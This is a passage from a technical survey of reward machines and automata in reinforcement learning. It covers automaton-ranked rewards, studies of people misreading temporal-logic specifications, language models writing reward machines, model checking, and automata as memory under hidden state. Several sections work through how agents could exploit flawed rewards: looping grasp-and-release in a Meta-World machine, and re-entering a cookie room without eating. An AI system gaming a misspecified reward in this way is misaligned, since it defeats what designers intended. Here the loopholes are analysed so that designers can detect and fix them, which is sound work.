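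The symbols in a fully learnable neural reward machine don't even refer to particular steps. Like the events that Shehab and colleagues' program learns, they are determined only up to renaming. One symbol might also combine coffee with an unrelated event that has the same effect on the rewards. An engineer has to work out what each symbol means, as with the hidden states of Early and colleagues' recurrent network. A machine with 30 states and 5 symbols also has 150 transitions to read.

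Dewidar and Umili call their approach far more explainable than standard deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. Finiteness does help, since an engineer can list all the transitions. But their experiments measured rewards, not whether people could understand the automaton or whether it matched the true task.

### From an automaton back to a learned reward

*RLAF*, or "reinforcement learning from automaton feedback" (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), starts with a finished automaton instead of inferring one. It uses the automaton to rank the agent's trajectories, then fits a reward function to the rankings. The automaton replaces the people who compare clips in the usual method.

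The simplest ranking gives each trajectory the score

score = w_s × (subtasks completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subtask),

where w_s is much larger than w_d. With weights of 10 and 1, a corridor agent that has fetched coffee and is back in the middle scores 10 − 1 = 9. One that is standing in the office without coffee scores −2, because the coffee is two cells away. The program records only that the first trajectory is better, and trains the reward function to give it a higher total by at least a set margin.

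The learned reward takes the machine state as input, along with the environment state and the action, so it can depend on history. In the static version, the program ranks trajectories from a random policy once and then trains the agent. In the dynamic version, it repeatedly trains the agent, ranks its new trajectories and updates the reward.

Alinejad and colleagues compared both versions with a handwritten reward, a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each subtask, and two other methods based on automata or temporal logic. They measured reward per step throughout training. The dynamic version performed best in two of four gridworlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. Both outperformed all the alternatives in a task of collecting items on a hilly track, and in a warehouse task where a robot had to fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, collect an item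 and deliver it.

The results are encouraging, but they don't show that rankings are better than rewards. The rankings include the distance to the next subtask, while the handwritten reward and the reward machine give no credit for getting closer, so the advantage may come from this extra information. Potential-based shaping with the same distances would have been a fairer comparison and would have preserved the optimal policy. The track and the warehouse also don't test memory much, because their states already record which items the agent has collected or which jobs it has finished.

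The automaton's transitions can also transfer what an agent learned in a small environment to a second agent in a larger one. The program averages the first agent's value estimates for each transition and uses the averages to score the second agent's trajectories. Agents trained with these scores learned faster on grids of up to 20 by 20. To check whether high scores reflected progress, the researchers had agents in one gridworld continue from the end of scored trajectories. Agents finished the task 94% of the time after trajectories with above-median scores, compared with 73% after the other trajectories.

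The detour's main advantage is that designers do not have to decide how much each transition is worth. They still have to choose a measure of distance, and obstacles can make that measure misleading, as they did for graded monitors on small grids. But the program only has to get the order right, and it can generate as many comparisons as needed automatically.

However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a care robot should deliver a patient's medicine and then a newspaper. Doing both is worth 10, delivering only the medicine is worth 9, and doing neither is worth 0. A learned reward that gives totals of 10, 1 and 0 ranks the outcomes correctly and, with a margin of 1, has no training loss. Suppose one plan always delivers just the medicine, while another does both jobs half the time and neither otherwise.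 The true expected values are 9 and 5, so the first plan is better. Under the learned reward they are 1 and 5, so the agent chooses the second plan and fails to deliver the medicine half the time.

Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method leads to a nearly optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the learned totals are close to the true ones for most trajectories. Rankings alone cannot ensure this, as the medicine example shows. The proof also assumes that the totals are accurate on the trajectories the trained agent will produce, which may be rare in the training data.

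The dynamic version can correct some mistakes. If the learned reward leads the agent to hold on to its coffee, the automaton ranks those trajectories below deliveries, and the next update can lower their reward. It can't correct the gamble with the medicine, because the ranking there is already right. A person also can no longer check the final reward by reading the automaton.

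## How well do people and language models write and check automata?

Much of the case for automata rests on the idea that people can read them. For example, a reader can see that the two-state coffee machine never rewards a visit to the office without coffee. Researchers often say the same about temporal logic, which designers use to write many of the specifications that become automata. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such specifications. Only three cited any social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

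### Approving unsafe specifications

Siu and colleagues tested the claim on 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants judged specifications for a simple grid game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairings of a map with a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the usual operators. For example, a rule might be "at every step from 0 to 20, stay more than one cell away from red". The participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

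On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A specification is safe only if it rules out every losing plan, which is much harder to check.

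People more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem.

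A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tried to help people by having them work through examples. Its 55 participants judged whether a specification guaranteed that an agent would reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Two groups had to draw routes before answering. Calling a specification valid required three winning routes that met it, and calling it invalid required one losing route. For one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

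| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and these figures are not comparable with the earlier 45%. In the group without checks, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to meet. Drawing correct routes did not prevent wrong approvals either, as people who approved an unsafe specification were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. Those routes were examples of success and could not show whether failure was also possible. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

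Both studies used an unfamiliar game and a single session, and many participants were beginners. Professionals checking a system they know well might do better, though the overconfidence of the familiar group is some reason to doubt this.

### Misreading the operators

Capture the flag combines two difficulties, understanding the formula and working out what it allows on a particular map. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the first by itself. They surveyed students in a university logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic before. These are the shares of answers that were wrong:

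| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row counts only the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues could link to a particular misreading, and it comes from yes-or-no questions, which people can answer correctly by guessing. Even so, writing a formula, which is what a designer has to do, was clearly the hardest task.

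Some students in both groups and a few researchers misunderstood the word "until". The rule "not in the office until coffee" requires the agent to get coffee at some point, so an agent that stays in the middle cell forever breaks it. Half of the first group of students, nine of the 11 in the second and two researchers overlooked this kind of requirement when they translated formulas into English. Others wrongly thought that in "x until y", x has to stop being true when y becomes true. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about using this catalogue of misreadings, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) set the two readings side by side.

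The word people most often left out of their formulas was "always". For example, "coffee implies eventually office" seems to require every coffee to reach the office, but without "always" in front, it applies only to the first step of the episode.

Four of the researchers' formulas contained a subtler mistake. One researcher, asked to write that a light is on in exactly one state, wrote the equivalent of "eventually, the light is on and from the next step it is always off". A light that flashes five times also satisfies this, because the part after "eventually" is true at the last flash. If a designer made the same mistake with a care robot that should give exactly one pill, the specification would let the robot give any number of pills as long as it eventually stopped.

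These surveys used infinite traces, but reward machines for tasks that end usually come from the finite-trace version of the logic. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the surveys to finite traces in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* and again found mistakes, even among experts.

### Are small diagrams easier?

These studies tested formulas, English text and decision trees, but not state diagrams. Their results probably carry over to small automata only in part.

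Someone who translates a formula into a small automaton and reads the result has a good chance of catching a misused operator. An automaton for "not in the office until coffee" shows whether the waiting state is accepting, and so whether the formula is satisfied if coffee never comes. The pill mistake would also be visible, because the arrow for a second pill would lead to a state from which the automaton can still accept.

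The other difficulty remains, because people playing capture the flag had to consider every route that a specification allowed on a given map, and a diagram of the specification doesn't show the map. The diagram also omits events that its designer forgot, and a reader who hasn't thought of them either will find nothing wrong. For example, if nobody thought about spilled coffee, the diagram has no arrow for it, and the machine stays in "has coffee" after a spill.

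The size of a specification presumably matters too. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but they only tested specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, and the coffee machine could be described in fewer than 17.

### How a language model writes a reward machine

If people make so many mistakes when they write specifications, a language model could write them instead. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, present a system that does this in four steps:

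1. A language model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes a reward machine as a list of states, transitions and rewards.
2. A second model, the critic, looks for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model revises the machine, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can take over as critic at any point.
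3. The first model writes a short Python function to detect each event, and a critic reviews these too. The function for "has key", for example, checks whether the object that the agent is carrying is a key.
4. The model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another program turns the instruction into a vector of numbers, which the agent receives along with its observation.

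The vectors replace bare state labels like u₁. Instructions with similar meanings get similar vectors, so an agent that has learned to pick up a blue key in one task can reuse that skill when another machine requires it.

In a task where the agent must pick up a key, use it to open a door and then reach a goal, the machine gives rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 for the three steps. Dropping the key before opening the door gives a reward of −0.2 and returns the machine to its first state. The agent learns from the sum of these rewards and the environment's own reward, which it gets only for completing the task.

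GPT-4o wrote the machines for the main experiments, and each result is an average over three runs. In three hard gridworld tasks with locked doors, the agent with the machine reached almost the maximum reward. The same learning algorithm made no progress without the machine, and neither did a version with a curiosity bonus or a language model that chose the actions itself. A reward calculated with the vision-language model CLIP, based on how well an image matched a written description of success, also failed in the gridworlds where the researchers tried it.

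In a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, the agent with the machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the agent without it made little progress. In most tasks in the Meta-World benchmark, robot arms also succeeded more often with a machine. In a gridworld with many combinations of rules and goals, a single agent performed well on ten tasks at once, but only with both the machine's rewards and the instruction vectors. Without further training, it also completed a new task made up of familiar steps.

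These results are strong for guiding exploration, but they are weaker evidence that language models state objectives correctly, because the environment always supplied the true reward for success. The competing learners in the main tests also got no reward for subtasks, so the comparison does not show whether a reward machine helps more than other forms of intermediate reward.

### How often are the machines wrong?

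People had to correct the machines in three of the seven environments or groups of environments that Creus Castanver and colleagues list:

| Environment | Problem with the first machine | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | A person asked for one |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Too few intermediate rewards | A person suggested rewarding new rooms or doors |
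| Meta-World robot arms | Agents grasped the object but did not move it to the goal | A person rescaled the rewards |

The first correction is a point in favour of readable machines, because someone could describe the missing case in a sentence and the model could add it. The robot arm problem became apparent from the agents' behaviour.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also had several open models write machines and event detectors for 1,000 gridworld tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and some were better at writing machines than code. However, another language model graded the results, and it could have missed the same cases as the models it graded. The tasks in this benchmark have formally defined rules and goals. A stricter test would run each machine on recorded episodes and compare its final state with whether the agent reached the goal.

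At least two of the six machines printed in the paper contain errors that such a program, or an even simpler one, would catch. The Minecraft-like machine lists rewards for stone, iron and diamonds on transitions that do not exist, so as printed, only wood earns a reward. Since the agent learned the whole sequence, the researchers probably ran code that differed from the printed machine.

The Meta-World machine has an error that lets the arm gain reward by repeatedly grasping and releasing the object. The machine gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, and takes away 0.4 when the arm lets go. Letting go also returns the machine to its first state, so the arm can repeat the loop for a net reward of 0.2 each time. Ignoring discounting, 15 loops earn 3.0, while the most the arm can earn by going straight through the task is 2.9. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that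 their rewards preserve the best policy if no loop has a positive net reward, and state that all their machines meet this condition. The trained arms still did well in most tasks, so they evidently did not get stuck in the loop. A language model wrote this machine, and the loop remained after a person adjusted the rewards.

Even a loop whose rewards sum to zero gives a small positive return when later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 0.2 for picking up a key and loses 0.2 for dropping it one step later gets 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002. Repeating this forever yields only about 0.1, much less than the reward for reaching the goal, so the loop does no harm here.

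Potential-based shaping removes any extra reward an agent could gain by repeatedly completing and undoing a step. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a potential function Φ(s) that measures progress, and adds a bonus for success. If holding the key raises Φ from 0 to 0.2, picking it up gives 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 and dropping it gives −0.2, which is discounted to −0.198, so the two cancel. At worst, a badly written Φ slows learning down. On two robot tasks where the competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time, this method succeeded almost every time. However, its program works out the current subtask from the current state alone, so it could not handle the corridor unless the state showed whether the agent had coffee.

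Current models write code much better than GPT-4o, which is now old, so they should make fewer mistakes of this kind. It is harder to predict whether they will also notice more of the unusual cases that a task description leaves out.

### Letting the rewards overrule the model

A language model's automaton can also serve as advice that the agent's experience can override, as in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024). The true rewards come from the environment, and the agent has to infer the reward machine behind them, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. The language model supplies an automaton that accepts the traces the model predicts could earn a reward.

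The inferred reward machine then has to agree with both this automaton and the recorded rewards. If the agent earns a reward on a trace that the automaton rejects, the automaton must be wrong. The program discards it, adds the trace to the prompt and requests another automaton. After a fixed number of attempts, it continues without advice.

Suppose the language model writes an automaton that wrongly rejects any trace with a second cup of coffee. The program drops the automaton as soon as the agent happens to fetch coffee twice, deliver it and earn a reward of 1. The program keeps an automaton that accepts too much, but the only harm is a smaller speed-up, because the reward machine still has to match the recorded rewards.

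Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that, if episodes are long enough, the agent almost surely reaches an optimal policy, however bad the language model's advice is. The required length is the larger of 2|M|(|A| + 1)n and |M|(|A| + 1)², where |M| is the number of environment states, |A| is the number of states in the true machine and n is the number in the largest automaton that the language model proposes. With a two-state machine and three-state automata, this is 54 steps for the corridor and 1,944 for an office with 108 cells. The corresponding guarantee from Xu and colleagues required more than 10³³ steps for that office.

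They tested the method with GPT-3.5-Turbo on two small tasks in which a car had to pass through intersections safely. Over five runs of each task, they report that learning was about 30% faster with the advice. When the advice was wrong and the program did not ask for a replacement, learning could take longer than with no advice.

The rewards can correct the language model's errors only because the environment provides correct rewards. If the machine is supposed to define the objective, the data can't show that it is wrong.

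### Checking with a program

A model checker considers every possible trace, which is the part of the job that people found hardest. Given a system and a property it should have, the checker either proves that the property always holds or returns a trace that violates it.

Take a coffee machine with no transition for spills, and the property "never pay for an empty cup". A second small automaton keeps track of whether the cup is full. The checker starts both automata together and follows every event from every pair of states it reaches:

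1. At the start, the pair is "no coffee yet" and "empty".
2. Coffee leads to "has coffee" and "full".
3. A spill leads to "has coffee" and "empty".
4. From there, a visit to the office pays 1, which breaks the property.

The checker returns the trace "coffee, spill, office". Each automaton has two working states, so the checker examines at most four pairs of states, even though there are infinitely many traces. It can also use a model of the building to ignore traces that cannot happen there, so the same machine would pass in a corridor where nothing ever spills. A similar search can add up the rewards around every loop, which would have exposed the loop in the Meta-World machine.

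Someone still has to think of the property to check. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will reveal the mistake. For example, a designer who forgets about spills when writing the machine may well forget them again when writing the properties.

Having two people or models write the machine independently can reduce this risk. A program can compare the two versions and find the shortest trace on which their rewards differ. A person then decides whether that trace, for example "coffee, spill, office", deserves a reward, which requires no temporal logic. The comparison finds a case that one writer missed, unless the other missed it too.

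When the environment is too complicated to model exactly, engineers can run the agent in a simulator and have a monitor check each recorded trace. Hurley and colleagues used such a monitor to check routes. Monitoring covers only the behaviour that occurs in the simulator, so it can find violations but can't prove there are none. Hurley and colleagues also suggest automatically showing people trajectories that barely meet a specification, since these are the most likely to go against what the designer wanted.

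### Checking a learned reward model

Engineers usually check a learned reward model on human comparisons held out from training, counting how often the model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. Accuracy benchmarks do the same with shared collections of comparisons. If a model correctly ranks every pair in a random sample of 299, an engineer can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 1% of pairs from the same source.

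Like random checks of an automaton, this guarantee does not cover the unusual behaviour that a trained agent may seek out. Average accuracy can also hide a systematic fault, such as ignoring the order of events. Engineers can write test pairs for faults they suspect, such as two transcripts with the same commands in different orders, but a correct answer on one pair doesn't guarantee one on the next.

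A proof about an automaton's transitions can cover every trace, including those that an agent would find only after long training. The proof assumes that events are detected correctly. Short functions like the one for "has key" are easy to inspect, but a neural network that detects coffee in a camera image has to be tested on examples, just like a learned reward model.

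## Can an automaton serve as memory when part of the state is hidden?

An agent whose event detectors never fail may still not see everything that matters. It can know that it has just pressed a button without knowing what the button did in another room. The automata in earlier sections mostly tracked progress through a task. An automaton can also track what is happening out of sight, but this requires a different way of choosing the automaton.

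### A cookie in one of two rooms

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, use a small world called the cookie domain to illustrate the problem. Three rooms open off a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, a new cookie replaces the old one, again at random in one of those two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in.

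The hallway looks the same whether or not the agent has pressed the button, and whichever rooms it has already checked. A policy that always makes the same choice there goes to one room forever and never eats anything. Choosing at random helps a little. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the hallway as a single cell and count visits to rooms. If the agent picks the orange room with probability b and splits the rest evenly, it needs 1/b visits on average to press the button and 2/(1 − b) more to find the cookie. The best b is about 0.41. Some memory does much better:

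| What the agent remembers | Average visits per cookie |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 |
| Whether there is a cookie | 3 |
| Whether there is a cookie, and whether the blue room was empty | 2.5 |

In other environments the gap can be arbitrarily large. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Singh and colleagues (1994).

The rewards alone don't show that the agent needs memory. A reward machine with a single state, which gives a reward of 1 for every "cookie eaten" event, is correct at every step. A program that looks for the smallest machine that fits the rewards, as Xu and colleagues' does, would return this one and leave the agent at 5.8 visits per cookie.

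### Making the next events predictable

One could look instead for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but comparing machines would then mean training a policy for each. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that the 2021 one extends, looks for a machine whose states help to predict what comes next. A machine is perfect if, for every history that can occur,

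Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

where o is an observation and u the machine state. In other words, someone who knows the current observation and machine state gains nothing from the rest of the history. A perfect machine for the cookie domain has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

Estimating all these probabilities would be expensive, especially if the observations are images, so the method counts possibilities instead. Let N(u, σ) be the set of event combinations that have ever come directly after combination σ while the machine was in state u. The program looks for the machine with at most a given number of states that minimises

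Σ ln |N(uₜ, σₜ)|,

summed over every step of every recorded trace. This is the cost of predicting each step by guessing uniformly among the possibilities.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway. With a one-state machine, five things can happen next: the agent enters the orange room, or it enters the green or blue room and finds a cookie or no cookie. The loss for that step is ln 5, or 1.61. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, the agent can't find a cookie in the blue room or find the green room empty. Three possibilities remain, and the loss falls to ln 3, or 1.10.

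### Searching for the machine

Before the search, the program can delete repeated event combinations, since ten steps in the hallway usually provide no more information than one. This reduces a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. Toro Icarte and colleagues then compared four searches. Two use standard solvers, which can prove that a solution to a small problem is optimal. The other two, local search and tabu search, start from a random machine and move to the best machine that differs from it in one transition. When none of these is better than the current machine, local search restarts from another random machine, while tabu search moves to the best one it has not visited recently.

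Each search had ten minutes on each of 120 problems:

| Search | Problems where it found the best machine, including ties | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 38 | 9,733 |
| Constraint programming | 60 | 7,900 |
| Local search with restarts | 85 | 7,252 |
| Tabu search | 28 | 7,325 |

Constraint programming did well on small sets of traces, but local search found the best machine, or tied for it, in all 30 problems with a million steps.

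The agent first takes 200,000 random steps, and the program uses them to find an initial machine. The agent then trains on pairs of observation and machine state. If something happens that should be impossible under the machine, the program adds the trace to its data and searches again. It adopts a new machine only if that machine scores better on the search objective, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch.

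Counterfactual updates need more care here because a step is no longer equally likely in every machine state. In the cookie domain, walking into the green room and finding a cookie is impossible if the machine state is "no cookie". The program therefore reuses a step only for machine states in which it has recorded the same events following. This removes impossible experiences but not those that are only more likely in one state than another.

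### When is a perfect machine enough?

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that if a machine is perfect, the best policy over observations and machine states is as good as any policy that remembers the whole history. They also prove that, given suitable events, a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state. The proof uses one machine state for each belief.

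Some environments have no perfect machine, because no finite machine can record every belief the agent might hold. Suppose the button also produces hints about which room the cookie is in, and each hint is right 80% of the time. The agent's belief then depends on how many more hints have pointed to one room than to the other, and that difference has no limit. A machine that stops counting at a difference of three would still lose little, because the agent is already over 98% sure by then. A perfect machine also isn't always necessary for acting optimally. In the cookie domain, three states are enough, and the fourth only improves the predictions.

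A more serious problem is that the search may miss a perfect machine even when one exists. With unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action, every perfect machine gets the best possible score, but imperfect machines may get it too. For example, a hidden force might turn upward moves into downward ones nine times in ten until the agent presses a button to switch it off. Climbing four cells against the force takes about 9,200 moves on average, so the agent needs to know whether the force is on. But an upward move can take the agent up or down whether the force is on or off. The search considers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so adding a state to track the button doesn't improve the score.

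Agents can solve this task by controlling their own memory. In *The act of remembering*, the agent has extra actions that write to a small store, whose contents it sees at the next step. One bit would be enough in principle, but agents did not learn to use one reliably. An agent can write "force off" before it has touched the button, and then act on that false record. Agents did better when they could store only observations they had made.

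### Are recurrent networks worse at this?

The usual alternative is a recurrent network, which learns what to remember while it learns to act. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their method with three algorithms that use LSTMs and a fourth that receives the last ten observations. They used the cookie domain and two other tasks. In one, symbols in one room indicate where the agent should go. In the other, the agent has to find two keys but can carry only one at a time, and a perfect machine for this task has seven states.

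The comparison gave the recurrent agents an advantage, since it used the best of at least 30 runs for each of them but the median of 30 runs for the new method. The recurrent agents also received the event labels as inputs. All of them beat random behaviour, but none made much progress on any task. Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain. In the keys domain, the version with counterfactual updates did considerably better than the version without.

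The recurrent agents had enough capacity for the task, so their failure more likely came from training. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) shows that the cookie domain needs only "flip-flop" memory, made of bits that events switch on and off, and simple recurrent networks can represent that. But the agents had to learn what to remember from rewards they rarely received, whereas a learned machine gets feedback from every event it fails to predict, even in episodes with no reward.

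Newer results support this explanation. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, gave agents a bonus for observations that were new within the episode. In one task, the agent has to look at an object near the start and remember it at a junction much later, where guessing succeeds half the time. In another, it has to discover an invisible path, and every wrong step sends it back to the beginning. These are average success rates over ten runs:

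| Task | Network | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember an object | LSTM | 50% | 98% |
| Remember an object | GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 50% | 92% |
| Remember a path | LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| Remember a path | GatedDeltaNet, a newer design | 17% | 63% |

The LSTM could remember the object once the agent had an incentive to look at it. Remembering a path also required a better network. As in the cookie domain, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the goal reproduces the path task's reward without recording any of the path. When Malegaonkar and colleagues instead gave a small reward for each step of progress along the path, GatedDeltaNet succeeded 67% of the time with no bonus.

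The older comparison is therefore good evidence for learning memory by predicting events, but weaker evidence against recurrent networks. Its recurrent agents were standard versions from 2016 and 2017 without such a bonus, and someone had to choose and build the event detectors the machine needed.

### One machine for the world and one for the reward

The perfect machine mixes two kinds of memory. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) separates them. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It gets a reward of 1 for sitting down after visiting the toilet. If it sits down too early, the episode ends with no reward.

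The smallest correct reward machine has two states, "toilet visited" and "toilet not visited", which don't give the agent enough information to act. In the corridor outside the locked room, the agent should go in if it has the key and fetch the key if it doesn't, but the machine is in the same state either way because the key never affects the reward directly. Wu and colleagues add a transition machine, which has the same structure but outputs the next observation instead of a reward. Here its two states are "has key" and "no key". The agent chooses its actions using its observation and the current state of each machine.

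A single machine with three states could also work. Splitting it in two allows each part to be the smallest machine that fits its own data, so the same fast state-merging algorithm can find both. The algorithm arranges the traces in a tree and merges two points if they never give different outputs for the same observation and action, and if all the further merges this forces are also consistent. The outputs are next observations for one machine and rewards for the other. With sufficiently complete traces, the algorithm provably returns the smallest correct machine.

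The program infers the transition machine first and adds its state to each observation before inferring the reward machine. Otherwise, the reward can seem to depend on history. For example, if the agent is rewarded for entering the locked room, the same move from the corridor gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. On a 25-by-25 grid, the resulting reward machine had two states. Without the transition machine's state in the observations, it had 15 states when inferred from 10,000 traces and 218 when inferred from 1,000.

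The method is also much faster than two earlier ones, at least on the tasks that Wu and colleagues designed:

| Grid | State merging | Integer programming (Hyde and Santos) | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 by 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 by 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

The program found the correct automaton on the largest of these grids, and an agent using the program's machines learned an optimal policy on the 25-by-25 grid. Wu and colleagues did not time Toro Icarte and colleagues' local search, because its running time depends on its settings. Wu and colleagues' method works only in deterministic environments, which rules out the cookie domain, where the button's effect is random.

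Learned reward models can have the same gap as the smallest reward machine. Early and colleagues gave their agent the hidden state of an LSTM trained to predict rewards. An LSTM trained this way is likely to store information about the toilet, but less likely to store information about the key if the key never affects the reward directly.

### Learning progress without seeing the automaton

A network can also learn to track progress from a yes-or-no label for each episode. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a predictor network to estimate, from the history so far, the probability that the agent will go on to satisfy the specification. An actor network then chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features. Unlike in the cookie domain, the agent sees the whole environment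 state, and only its progress through the task is hidden.

The idea works because different machine states usually mean different chances of success. Suppose an agent in the middle of the coffee corridor moves at random and has three moves left. It will complete the delivery with probability 62.5% if it has coffee and 12.5% if it doesn't. A predictor that gets both numbers right must have recorded whether the agent has coffee.

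Brozovich and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the predictor's error is at most ε and that, in any given place, the success probabilities of any two machine states differ by more than 4ε. Then two histories that end in the same place have the same machine state exactly when their predictions differ by at most 2ε, so the actor can recover the machine state and, in principle, act optimally. In the corridor example, the gap is 50 percentage points, so the predictor's error has to be below 12.5 percentage points.

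The assumption about the gap can easily fail. Suppose an agent in a corridor must collect coffee from one end and mail from the other. In the middle, an agent with only the coffee and one with only the mail have the same chance of success if they move at random, but they need to go in opposite directions. The proof also ignores the time remaining. With two moves left instead of three, the agent without coffee has no chance of success, although its machine state is the same. The theorem needs a clock in the environment state, or episodes without a time limit.

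In practice, the features contained the machine state. A linear classifier could predict the state from them with over 99% accuracy in two tasks for a four-legged robot, and with 94% accuracy in a counting task. In one robot task, the method's average reward was 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton, although it learned more slowly.

In the counting task, the agent must do one errand n times and then another n times, for as large an n as possible. Four of five Actor-Predictor runs reached n = 9, and the fifth reached 1. A method using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15 reached 2, and two methods with the same kind of network as Actor-Predictor but no predictor reached about 1. However, Actor-Predictor also gave extra weight to its most successful episodes, and it reached only 1 without that weighting. The weighting may therefore explain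 much of its lead over the methods without a predictor.

### Remembering is not the same as wanting

The four states of the perfect cookie machine describe where the cookie might be, but they don't encode the goal of eating it. The definition of a perfect machine doesn't constrain its rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues set these afterwards to the average reward the environment gave on each transition, so the machine reproduces any error in the environment's reward.

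Better memory can even make the error more harmful. Suppose the designer wants the agent to eat cookies but writes a reward of 1 for entering a room that contains one. An agent with the perfect machine can press the button once, find the cookie, then walk in and out of that room forever without eating it. This earns 1 per visit, compared with 0.4 if it ate each cookie it found. An agent without memory could exploit the same mistake, but it would have no record of which room to return to and would earn at most about 0.5 per visit.

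Actor-Predictor depends on a correct objective too, because its labels come from a program that checks each episode against the specification.

In the flawed cookie task, a designer who reads the learned machine can move the reward from finding a cookie to eating it without changing the four states.

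## What happens when the agent cannot tell whether an event has occurred?

In the cookie domain, the agent always knew which events had just occurred, even when it could not see their effects. Real detectors make mistakes, such as registering "coffee picked up" when the cup is empty. The agent may then know exactly what earns reward but not how much of the task it has completed.

### A known machine and unreliable events

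*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for this problem. The agent knows the reward machine but cannot consult the true labelling function. It has a noisy model that estimates, from the agent's observations and actions so far, whether an event has occurred. For example, the model might give a 70% chance that the coffee event has just occurred. The model could be a sensor, a small classifier or a large pretrained network. During training the agent receives the true rewards, computed from the true events, but after training it has to act without them.

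Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable decision process whose hidden state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩, where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. This is the product process with the true labelling function, except that the agent gets only an observation of s and never sees u.

The noisy model doesn't appear in this process. It computes its outputs from a history the agent already has, so it cannot change which policy is best, though it can make that policy much easier to learn. Seeing the true events would help even an ideal agent, but only if part of the environment is hidden. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and nothing the agent observes reveals the result. The agent can only guess, and gets an average reward of 0.5 per press. If it could see the true event "heads", it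 would get 1 per press.

### Three ways to track the machine state

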